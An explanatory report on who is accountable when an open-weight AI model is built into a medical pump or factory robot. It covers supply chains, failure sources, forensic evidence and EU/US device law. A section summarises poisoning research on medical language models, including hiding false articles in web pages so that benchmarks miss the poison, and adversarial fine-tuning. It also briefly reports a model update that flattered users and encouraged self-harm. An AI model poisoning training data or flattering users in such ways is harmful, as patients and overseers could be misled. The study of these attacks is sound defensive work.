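# Who is accountable when an open-weight AI model is embedded in a safety-critical device

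## How does an open-weight model end up in a safety-critical device, and who is involved?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. A company that makes infusion pumps, diagnostic scanners or factory robots can adapt such a model and build it into a product, often with no agreement beyond the licence posted with the files. The organisation that trained the model, the model developer, may never learn that the product exists. The company that builds the model into a device and sells the device under its own name is the integrator, and the hospital, clinic or factory that uses the device is the deploying institution. If the device hurts someone, responsibility has to fall on one or more of these three parties.

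Weights are numbers, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines as the parameters that fix a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. During training, a computer changes these numbers, billions of them in a large model, until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The model is the finished file of numbers plus a fairly short program to run it. Developers who publish weights usually keep back the training data and code, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prefers "open-weight" to the looser "open source". A device maker can run and change such a model but cannot look up the data it learned from.

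### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The alternative is to keep the weights on the developer's servers. A customer's software sends a request over the internet through an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program calls another) and receives only the model's answer. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against open release of the most capable models, points out that the developer loses each of these powers over any downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, compress it, build it into something else and pass it on without the developer knowing.

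Two OpenAI models show how fixing a hosted model differs from fixing an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If a similar fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, the company could have posted a corrected file and asked people to switch, but existing copies would have stayed the same. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and puts the open model's downloads at more than three million a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also accepts that a fix works only if the companies downstream choose to install it. Z.AI, a Chinese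 company that publishes open models, co-wrote that framework.

Device makers still have good reasons to want their own copy. A developer can replace a model behind an API after the product that uses it is finished. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on generative AI. One of its questions concerns such changes, which the device maker did not start, according to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A downloaded copy stays the same until the integrator alters it. It also runs without a network connection, and patient data can stay in the building. However, nobody upstream will notice or repair a fault in the field.

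*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) observes that closed models also tend to come with ready-made filters on their inputs and outputs. A company building on an open model has to find or write its own. That gap probably matters less for a medical device than in arguments about misuse, because a filter meant to block dangerous chemistry would not catch a misplaced decimal point in a morphine dose from either kind of model.

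### The chain from training to use

The model developer trains the model, choosing the data, the method and the safety tests. At this point, the developer knows more about the model's weaknesses than anyone else, but not which products will use it. A general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, might end up in a homework app or a ventilator, and its developer cannot test it for ventilation the way a ventilator company would.

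**Publication.** The developer then puts the weights on a repository, usually with a model card, a short document that gives test results and recommended uses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the best-known repository, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and its users increasingly post altered versions of existing models. A repository can remove a file from its own site, but it can't remove copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere.

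Some altered versions of a model come from third parties with no tie to its developer or the device maker. They may fine-tune the model, training it further on new data to suit a task, or quantise it, storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a small, cheap chip. They know what they changed but may record little of it. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, so the results on the original model card may no longer describe the file that a device maker downloads. Casper and colleagues add that it becomes harder to work out who is accountable for a harm when many parties have handled a model, often in several countries.

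The integrator, which builds the model into the device, makes the most decisions. It picks a copy of the model, may fine-tune it again, and states the intended purpose, meaning the use for which it sells the device. It also writes the software around the model, including any hard limit on dose or speed that the model cannot override, and can test the finished device as much as its budget allows. However, Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that device makers may have limited access to proprietary information about a model they did not build. The trade outlet MedTech Dive reports that the FDA can face the same difficulty. Open weights ease part of this problem because the integrator can probe the model directly, but they don't reveal undisclosed training data.

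**Approval.** The checks required before sale depend on the product and the country. A regulator may review the integrator's evidence. In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body does this for riskier products, while the integrator itself declares conformity for many lower-risk ones. In each case, the assessment covers the device. Under the approach in FDA's discussion paper, as Innolitics quotes it, evaluation would cover "the final user-facing device" and not the foundation model (a large model that others build on) on its own. The model developer normally takes no part in the assessment.

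The hospital or factory buys the device based on its approval, its instructions and whatever the seller will disclose, which may not be much. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of the 1,357 AI-enabled devices that FDA had authorised were linked to a registered prospective trial, a study that follows patients forward in time. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission.

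Once the device is in use, the deploying institution controls who operates it, what training they get, which settings apply and whether anyone checks the output. It is also the first to see an accident. Hospitals and doctors do not accept that this makes them answerable for the AI. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. With an open model, the device maker and the model developer may be separate companies that have never been in contact. Downloading a model also doesn't set up a way for news of a fault to get from the institution back to the people who trained it.

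One organisation can also hold several of these roles. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model for its own wards does much of an integrator's work, whether or not it considers itself one.

### What "accountable" can mean

People use the word for different things, and a single company need not carry all of them.

In regulation, being accountable means answering to an authority. Before selling a device, a company must produce and sign evidence that the device is safe. After sale, it must report serious incidents, investigate them and, if necessary, take the product off the market. The law usually places these duties on the manufacturer, which in this chain is the integrator. A regulator can act on a breach even if nobody has been hurt.

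For an injured person, accountability means compensation. A court starts from the injury and works back to who is liable, and the regulator's approval does not always settle that question. Whoever pays first may have a right, called recourse, to recover some or all of the money from another responsible party.

Accountability can also mean doing the safety work, such as checking the data, running the tests, setting the dose ceiling, watching the device in service and installing the patch. Who can do this work depends on who has the files and the knowledge. François and colleagues describe the companies that build AI systems as often the final link in turning safety policy into practice, and they treat safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. This fits a pump with a good dose limiter, but it is less reassuring when only the model developer could have seen the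 fault. The integrator then takes responsibility for behaviour it could not fully inspect, while the organisation best able to explain that behaviour may have no obligation to the patient.

Claims for injury mostly rest on strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, the injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, even if the manufacturer was careful. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that someone owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and caused the harm as a result.

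Suppose a pump delivers ten times the right dose even though its maker ran every test a careful company would run. A strict liability claim against the maker may well succeed, but a negligence claim will probably fail. The injured person can also bring a negligence claim against parties that did not make the product, such as a hospital that ignored an alarm. They then have to prove what a careful organisation would have done, and there may be little settled practice to cite for AI models in devices.

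### Two invented cases

**Case A** involves a hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. An EU company downloads an open general-purpose model and fine-tunes it to recommend and set doses. It builds the model into the pump and sells the pump under its own name. A hospital buys the pump, and a patient there receives an overdose. The company and the model developer have no contract and have never been in touch.

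*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* addresses the legal problem the company starts with, which is how a provider can fine-tune a pre-trained general system for one medical task and then make claims about its safety under EU device rules. It proposes reasoning backwards, starting with the intended users and the hazards of each use, and only then weighing the technical options. In case A, the company would start with the nurse and the patient and consider the model's general test scores late in the process.

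**Case B** is a factory robot arm. An installer, a firm that fits out production lines, connects a manufacturer's arm to an open-weight vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The installer adapts the model to the job and hands the installation over to the factory. Later the arm strikes a worker. The installer is the integrator, though it made neither the arm nor the model. The deploying institution is the factory, which is probably also the injured worker's employer.

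### What is already on the market

The nearest real device to case A is UpDoc, an app that FDA cleared in December 2025. It gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions on their insulin. Patients report blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software computes the instructions from limits and rules that a clinician has set, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. (A 510(k) is the US route for a device sufficiently similar to one already on the market.) FDA also approved a plan for certain later changes, provided the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. The law firm Steptoe describes the app as a language model for conversation combined with a locked algorithm for dosing.

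That design is much more cautious than the pump in case A, where the model sets the dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) argues that the main worry with UpDoc is whether the model extracts the right facts from the patient and passes them on correctly. UpDoc also doesn't appear to use an open model. FDA's public record doesn't identify any language model, and the 2024 press reports that Innolitics cites named closed ones, including GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. The version that FDA cleared could use a different model.

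Other products bring language models or foundation models into regulated medicine:

- In the EU, a notified body certified Prof. Valmed, which uses a large language model to support doctors' decisions on diagnosis and treatment, in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. VDE (2025), a German technology association that worked with the company, calls it the first AI-supported tool of its type to get there.
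- In the UK, TORTUS uses a language model to transcribe consultations and draft the clinical record. Its maker has declared it a Class I device, the lowest class, without outside certification, as the *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* records.
- In the US, FDA cleared chest X-ray software in 2026 that Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes as reportedly among the first of its kind derived from a foundation model.

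As of early December 2026, no authorised medical device has been publicly confirmed to run on an open-weight general-purpose model. This is weak evidence that none exists, because FDA's list of AI-enabled devices is long and manufacturers need not advertise which model they used. The consultancy IntuitionLabs counted 1,524 entries on the list, the latest from 30 March 2026. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, but a hospital could not tell from such a tag alone whether the weights were open.

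Open models for medicine and robotics are easy to find. In 2025, Google released MedGemma, a family of open-weight models for medical text and images. *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices* (Blatti, 2026) cites it as an example of the move from general-purpose to specialised medical models. For robots, a research team published the vision-language-action model OpenVLA in 2024. In 2025, the start-up Physical Intelligence released the weights of its π0 model, and Nvidia released those of GR00T N1, which it designed for humanoid robots. Industrial machinery has no public list comparable to the FDA's, so it is hard for outsiders to know how many factory arms, if any, run on one of these models in daily production.

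## Which failures start in the model, and which in the device or its use?

When a device that contains an AI model injures someone, each company involved has a reason to blame someone else. The pump maker in case A can blame the model it downloaded. The model developer can blame the pump maker's fine-tuning, and both can blame a nurse who typed in the wrong body weight. Who is liable depends largely on which of them is right.

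A fault can enter during the original training, during later fine-tuning or compression, when the integrator builds the device, when staff use it, or over the following years as patients and medical practice change. Often a party other than the one that introduced the fault could also have stopped it from causing harm. For example, a fixed dose ceiling in a drug pump would block a tenfold overdose whether the error came from bad training data or a bad sensor.

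### Faults that arrive with the download

A language model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and some of that text is wrong. People can also plant falsehoods in it, which researchers call data poisoning. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack by adding AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular training dataset. Replacing just 0.001% of the training data with false text was enough to make the model produce harmful medical text more often. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025), gives the increase as 4.8% in answers to prompts designed to provoke harm. The model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

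An attacker could get false articles into a model's training text without access to the developer's computers. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, describes hiding the articles in the code of web pages, where a program collecting training text would pick them up. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

The unchanged benchmark scores are a particular worry for a device maker because a good score is often the main evidence that comes with a downloaded model. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) warns that standard tests cannot distinguish a corrupted model from a sound one, and that a hospital may later mistake the upstream defect for an attack on the running system. The model developer is best placed to screen the data, but the same review calls full screening by medical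 experts impractical and prohibitively expensive.

The integrator can still catch some of the model's harmful outputs. Alber's team also built a checker that compares a model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful outputs, and about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. It works with any model and runs on consumer-grade hardware. But a miss rate of about 8% would be far too high for an infusion pump, and a database of general facts may not contain the right dose for a particular patient.

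Training can make a model behave dangerously even when no one attacks it. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) tested models on illogical requests about medicines, using 550 common drugs, each with one brand name and one generic name. The models did not reliably refuse, even when they could identify the request as factually flawed. A test of drug knowledge alone would have missed the problem. The developer could have reduced it in training, and an integrator could have found it by testing the model with illogical requests as well as sensible ones.

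### Faults added by fine-tuning and compression

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's earlier training, including any training to refuse dangerous requests. The integrator can therefore damage behaviour it never meant to change, even when it fine-tunes on harmless data.

Bad fine-tuning data can also implant new errors. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) fine-tuned models on poisoned samples for disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment tasks. Open and proprietary models were both vulnerable, and the poisoned data did not markedly degrade their performance. From the outside, the resulting errors look just like those caused by an attacker who poisoned the original training data years earlier. But the integrator could have prevented these errors, because it chose the fine-tuning data and could have inspected all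 of it. A device maker's dataset is usually small enough for that, being tiny next to the original one.

Compressing a model can introduce faults. If the pump maker tests the full model on a large server and then compresses it to fit the pump's chip, the tests don't cover the version the pump runs. If someone else compressed the model and posted it online, that person may have introduced the fault, but the maker chose that copy and could have tested it.

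Choosing a small model is also a safety decision. *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework* (2025) ran psychiatric safety tests on 14 models with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters. It used the models' rates of missed warnings to estimate two probabilities from device risk management: that a hazard leads to a hazardous situation, and that this situation leads to harm. Estimates of the first ranged from 2 in 100 million to 26 in 100,000. Larger models generally did better, with notable exceptions. The absolute figures are not very reliable because they rest on synthetic conversations and a chain of assumptions, but they vary so widely that an integrator can't treat open models as interchangeable.

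### Faults in the device around the model

A sound model can still cause an overdose if the device gives it the wrong information. If the pump's software sends body weight in pounds to a model that takes kilograms, the model can do the arithmetic correctly and still recommend more than twice the right dose.

*Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hager and colleagues tested language models on 2,400 real patient cases. The models misread laboratory results and departed from diagnostic guidelines, and their answers depended on the order and quantity of the information. The misreading is a weakness of the model, but the integrator decides which results to send and in what order, and can test whether reordering them changes the dose.

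The integrator also decides what happens to the model's answer. *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that written instructions control a model only weakly. The researchers posed as a clinician who enters a case and asks for more advice as the situation develops, using GPT-4 and Llama-3, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave the models one or several examples of answers that would keep software outside FDA's definition of a medical device, and ran every combination of inputs five times because the same text can produce different answers. Both models still gave device-like advice, most often in emergencies. In a likely cardiac arrest, both recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 also suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which is a job for a trained clinician.

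This was a simulation with two models that are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Still, a pump maker should not rely on a sentence in the prompt to keep a dose in range when a few lines of ordinary code can reject any dose above the limit.

The installer in case B has similar choices. It decides where to mount the camera, and a model trained on images taken at one angle may perform badly at another. It can also fit a speed cap and a sensor that stops the arm when someone comes close, neither of which depends on the model being right.

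### Misuse, drift and missing updates

Hospitals can use a device for something its maker never intended. According to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*, the patient-safety organisation ECRI put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026. Those chatbots are general products not designed for care. A pump has a narrower purpose, but a ward might still use an adult pump on a newborn. That looks like the hospital's fault if the instructions exclude newborns. If the pump accepts a body weight of three kilograms without a warning, the maker also missed an easy chance to prevent the accident.

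Some apparent user errors start in the device's design. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical device that reports diabetes risk as log odds, a statistical scale that most people struggle to convert into a probability. The algorithm works, but doctors keep getting the diagnosis wrong because they misread its output. When staff trust a plainly wrong recommendation, the hospital may also have failed in its own duties.

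A downloaded model stays the same when the conditions it is used in change. The hospital may start treating older patients, or the link between a test result and the right treatment may shift. Babic and colleagues call the first covariate shift and the second concept drift. Neither is easy to see in a single case. If a device gives one patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been right, since it left a 20% chance of no disease. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are too high. The hospital has the outcome data needed to detect this, but the maker usually has the expertise to interpret it, so preventing these failures depends on the two sharing data.

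Updating a model can also introduce faults. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* (2026) argues that version changes "cannot be silent" and need regression testing, which means repeating old tests to check that nothing has got worse. EU and UK device rules also call for controlled changes, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The pump maker should therefore test a corrected model before installing it. It should also watch for corrections, and if it never does, a known fault in the old model becomes partly the maker's failure.

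### What has gone wrong in the field

Records from real devices mostly concern AI built for one purpose, such as finding a tumour on a scan, and provide little direct evidence about general-purpose open models. Radiology accounts for 78% of the FDA-cleared AI devices counted in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). In the EU, *Blocking the Reflection* (2026) found that only one language-model system for decisions about individual patients, Prof. Valmed, was classed as a medical device in January 2026.

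Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these, and delayed or lost functions another 44. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the 510(k) route. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, which suggests but doesn't prove that makers could have caught many faults by testing. The count leaves out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so it may miss many corrected faults.

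The stated causes of AI-enabled medical device recalls are mostly design problems. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls by root cause. Software design accounted for 42%, device design for 8% and use error for 1%, and firms were still investigating another 23%. None of the categories separates a trained model from the ordinary code around it, so "software design" could cover either a badly trained network or a mix-up of units in the code.

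Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall. Usage problems were reported for 12 of the recalled devices and software problems for 11. These figures don't necessarily contradict Chen's findings, because Ren's team counted any problem reported about a device, whereas Chen's team counted the official cause of each recall. A confusing display could appear as a usage problem in one study and a design fault in the other. Ren's team also found recalls for 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, as a pump does, and for 2.1% of standalone software. Hardware has faults of its own, so this gap is not a measure of AI failure.

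The best-known reports of injury involve TruDi, a system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Reuters (2026) counted unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before TruDi's maker added AI. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas and allege that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries. Acclarent, the Integra subsidiary that sold TruDi, denies the allegations and says it distributed the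 system but did not design or manufacture it.

The before-and-after comparison is suggestive but weak because it doesn't account for how many operations used TruDi in each period. More use would produce more reports even if the AI changed nothing.

Two other makers disputed what the reports meant. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that its device had missed only one such event and that data display problems explained some of the others. It had also told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some incidents. Another report said that Sonio Detect, which analyses fetal ultrasound images, was mislabelling body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

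FDA's reporting system often cannot settle such disputes. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. All of them lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, which might mean that those products were faulty or that their makers were unusually diligent about reporting. In one case, the software maker HeartFlow reported an injury after a false negative, then traced the mistake to a human analyst. Adverse events are also under-reported across medical devices generally. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes research that found at least 12,000 adverse events missing from FDA's count.

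### Proving where the fault arose in case A

Suppose the pump in case A gave ten times the right amount of morphine. An investigator would want the following evidence, which several organisations hold between them.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs exactly as the model received them, with units and times | Whether a sensor, a typing mistake or the pump's software supplied wrong data | Hospital or pump maker, depending on where the pump stores its logs |
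| The model's raw answer and the dose delivered | Whether other software changed a correct answer, or failed to block a wrong one | Pump maker |
| The exact model file, a digital fingerprint of it, and its settings | Which model was running, so that an expert can rerun it | Pump maker |
| The original download | Whether the fault existed before fine-tuning or compression | Pump maker, or the repository if the file is still there |
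| Fine-tuning data, test results and change records | Whether the maker introduced the fault or had seen signs of it | Pump maker |
| Alarms, overrides, ward settings and staff training | Whether staff used the pump as instructed | Hospital |
| Original training data and internal safety tests | Why the model learned the error, and whether the developer knew | Model developer |

An investigator first compares the model's inputs with the patient's chart. If the patient's weight was wrong, the investigator has to find out whether the error came from a nurse entering it or the software converting it. If the inputs were right, the investigator then compares the model's answer with the dose given. If the answer was correct but the dose was wrong, the fault lies in the integration, and the model developer has a strong case that it is not accountable.

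If the answer itself was wrong, an expert can rerun the model to try to reproduce the error. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one run without the error proves little. If an error appears once in 10,000 runs, the expert needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the pump recorded its settings and the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, the expert may be able to reproduce the original answer exactly using the same software and hardware.

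The expert would then give the same case to the original, unaltered model. If it makes the same mistake, the fault was probably already in the model the maker downloaded. If only the pump's version makes it, the maker's fine-tuning or compression is a likely cause. The comparison is not always conclusive, because the original model may never have learned to answer in the pump's format, and a weakness in it might show up only after further training. Even if the fault clearly began in the original model, the maker would still have to explain why the pump had no dose ceiling.

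Anyone who kept the file of an open-weight model can test it years later to check whether it caused a failure, which may not be possible with a model behind an API. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, point out that nobody can reproduce a trial of a proprietary model if the report gives neither the version nor the access date. Only half of the randomised trials they checked specified the version. Published studies may still be little help to a court, even for open models, because by mid-2026 the newest model in a medical study was on average about 18 months old when the study appeared. The model in a medical pump might be newer than any model studied, or a compressed variant that no study covers.

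The model file contains no list of the documents used in training and no record of which document changed which weight. Training uses a vast number of documents, and each one slightly adjusts the same set of weights, so their effects are mixed together. An expert can show that the model multiplies a certain dose by ten, find the wording that triggers the error, and sometimes get a model to repeat passages it has memorised. But none of this shows whether the error came from a poisoned web page, a misprinted textbook or a poor choice of training method, or whether the developer ever checked. Those facts matter most in a negligence claim, and they are in the developer's own records.

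The pump maker will probably investigate first. Chen and colleagues explain that in US recalls, the manufacturer analyzes the root cause and the FDA checks its reasoning. Babic and colleagues want independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths. Without it, the company with the most to lose has most of the evidence, and the patient has almost none. EU product liability law partly addresses this by letting courts presume a defect in some cases. But to learn why the model failed, the patient's lawyers would have to get records from a developer that never sold the hospital anything and may be on another continent.

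## Who answers to medical device regulators for a model the manufacturer did not build?

The pump maker in case A answers for the whole pump, including the model it downloaded. Both the EU and the US place this duty on the company that gives a product its medical purpose and sells it as a finished device. After an overdose, the regulator will write to the pump maker, which remains responsible even if the fault was in the model's weights. The model developer normally has no duties under medical device law unless it presents its model as a medical product.

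### Why the pump maker is the manufacturer

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a manufacturer as a person or company that makes a device, or has someone else design or make it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. By signing the EU declaration of conformity, which states that the device meets the law, the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance. The regulation has no exception for parts that came from elsewhere.

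A product counts as a medical device because of its intended purpose. Under EU law, that purpose is defined by the label, instructions, sales material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), written by representatives of the member states, adds that the risk of harm does not determine whether software is a medical device. Device law therefore covers a simple program that calculates a patient's risk of prostate cancer but may not cover a general chatbot that gives dangerous advice about drugs. The guidance is not binding, but notified bodies and manufacturers rely on it. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a revised version in June.

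US law also defines a device by its intended use. FDA works out that use from labelling, advertising, the product's design and the circumstances in which a company sells it. FDA's quality rules treat whoever designs, makes or assembles a finished device as the manufacturer.

### What could turn a model developer into a manufacturer

Carra, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) explain in *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* that general-purpose language models are not automatically medical devices under either system, but that a model might become one if someone develops, fine-tunes or modifies it for a more specific medical purpose.

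Giving a model away does not put its developer outside device law. The Medical Device Regulation covers devices supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The consultancy Johner Institute advises that publishing software as open source does not change the regulatory requirements. A general model's developer is outside device law because the model has no medical purpose, but the developer can lose that status by writing that the model is intended for medical use.

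A model card gives a model a medical purpose if it offers "morphine doses for adults after surgery", but not if it only describes a system for answering questions and writing code. MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical family, falls between these cases. Google presents it as a starting point that developers must adapt and test, and states that its outputs are not meant to inform diagnosis or treatment directly. This resembles advice from the Johner Institute, which lists research, training and the development of medical devices as purposes that keep software outside device law, and recommends stating explicitly that the software is not a device. Such a disclaimer would probably have little effect if the same company's advertising urged hospitals to dose patients with the model, because the EU definition of intended purpose includes promotional statements.

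It is unclear whether medical fine-tuning alone makes a model a medical device. Training on medical text makes a model better at medicine without tying it to a particular use. A model trained only to set insulin doses, and published with instructions for patients, would be much harder to describe as a research tool.

Under the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, also takes on a manufacturer's duties. A service company that replaces the weights inside hospitals' pumps has modified a device, but a volunteer who compresses a general model has not. A replacement part made specifically for a device counts as a device itself if it significantly changes the original's performance. A firm selling "improved" weights for one brand of pump could therefore become a manufacturer, but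 a developer posting a corrected general model would not. Hospitals that build devices only for their own patients follow separate, lighter rules.

### Open-source insulin dosing as a comparison

Some people with type 1 diabetes already rely on dosing software that volunteers publish for free. These automated insulin delivery systems read a glucose sensor, calculate how much insulin the person needs and control the pump. Diabettech's *Bolt AI into your loop*, a blog article about adding language models to such systems, accepts that they are medical devices by function. The defence is that nobody places them on the market, because volunteers publish source code and each user compiles it into an app, so the user is manufacturing a device for personal use.

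On this reading, volunteers lose the defence if they distribute finished apps or run an online service that advises users on their settings, even if they charge nothing. This is a blogger's interpretation, not a court ruling, but it fits the regulation's definition of supply.

The US non-profit Tidepool chose to become a manufacturer. It built its app on the volunteers' open-source code, took on the regulatory duties and obtained FDA clearance in January 2023. Tidepool answers to FDA for the app, and its use of the volunteers' code did not make them manufacturers. The pump maker in case A is in much the same legal position as Tidepool.

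The pump maker is in a worse technical position than Tidepool, whose engineers could read the dosing code line by line and trace a wrong dose to the function that produced it. No engineer can read the model's billions of weights that way. The volunteers' defence also applies less well to weights than to source code, because a weights file needs only a standard program to run. A developer who published an insulin-dosing model for patients to use at home would be doing something close to distributing a finished app.

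### What the EU requires before the pump goes on sale

The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Three of its classification rules could apply to the pump:

- **Rule 11** covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It starts in class IIa, but moves to IIb if such a decision may cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it may cause death or irreversible deterioration.
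- **Rule 12** covers powered devices that deliver medicines. They fall into class IIa, or IIb if the way they deliver the medicine is potentially hazardous.
- **Rule 22** puts a treatment device into class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient. The rule names closed-loop systems, which measure the patient and adjust treatment themselves, as an example.

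When more than one classification rule applies, the strictest determines the device's class. If the pump in case A adjusts morphine according to the patient's breathing, Rule 22 puts it in class III. Having a nurse approve every dose might avoid that rule, but Rule 11 would probably still put the pump in class III, because a decision based on a wrong recommendation could kill the patient. Diabettech places software that informs insulin treatment in class IIa or IIb under Rule 11, which looks too low for a complete closed-loop system. The European Commission proposed a broad revision of the regulation in December 2025, so the classes may change.

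The pump must also meet general safety requirements. It must deliver medicine accurately enough to keep the patient safe, have a way to prevent or signal a dangerous dosing error, and prevent, as far as possible, the accidental release of a dangerous amount. Its software must be repeatable and reliable, and the manufacturer must reduce the risk from any single fault. These requirements would be hard to meet if the pump relied on the model alone to keep doses safe. The obvious solution is a fixed dose ceiling outside the model's control.

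The manufacturer's quality system must cover how it selects and controls suppliers. A notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year, makes an unannounced visit at least every five years, and can inspect suppliers' premises where appropriate. A manufacturer that buys motors can write audit rights into the contract, but the developer of an open-weight model has made no such agreement, so the manufacturer can't give an auditor access to the developer's premises.

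The pump maker has to rely on what it can check for itself. It can record where the model file came from and exactly which copy it used, explain why it chose that model, and test the model for its use in the pump. The notified body may ask for more tests and can refuse a certificate if the evidence is too weak, even if it is weak because the developer withheld information.

For a class III device, the notified body examines the technical file and clinical evidence for that product. For most class IIa and IIb devices, it examines a representative sample of the maker's files. If the pump stayed in class IIb under Rule 12, the notified body would also send its clinical assessment to the Commission, which would pass it to an expert panel. The panel considers how novel the device is, among other things, and has 60 days to give an opinion if it decides to give one.

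### Software of unknown provenance

Device makers have used other people's software for decades and have a standard procedure for it. IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software, classes this software as "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software that was not developed for the device, and older software without adequate development records. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* concludes that many open-source language models would count as SOUP.

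The standard requires the manufacturer to identify the component, define what the device needs from it, and manage the risk that it fails, but not to reconstruct how the component's developers worked. The required tasks are easier for an ordinary software library than for an AI model.

| Task under IEC 62304 | Ordinary mathematics library | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the component | Name, supplier and version number | The same, plus a digital fingerprint, because altered copies circulate under similar names |
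| Define what it must do | Return a correct result to a stated precision | Stay within a permitted dosing error, though nobody can list every input it might meet |
| Define the hardware and software it needs | Usually documented | Usually documented, but compression or a different chip can change answers |
| Review known faults | Public list of bugs | Often only general limitations on a model card and scattered user reports |
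| Plan for updates | Install the patch and test the affected functions | Test everything again, because new weights can change any answer |

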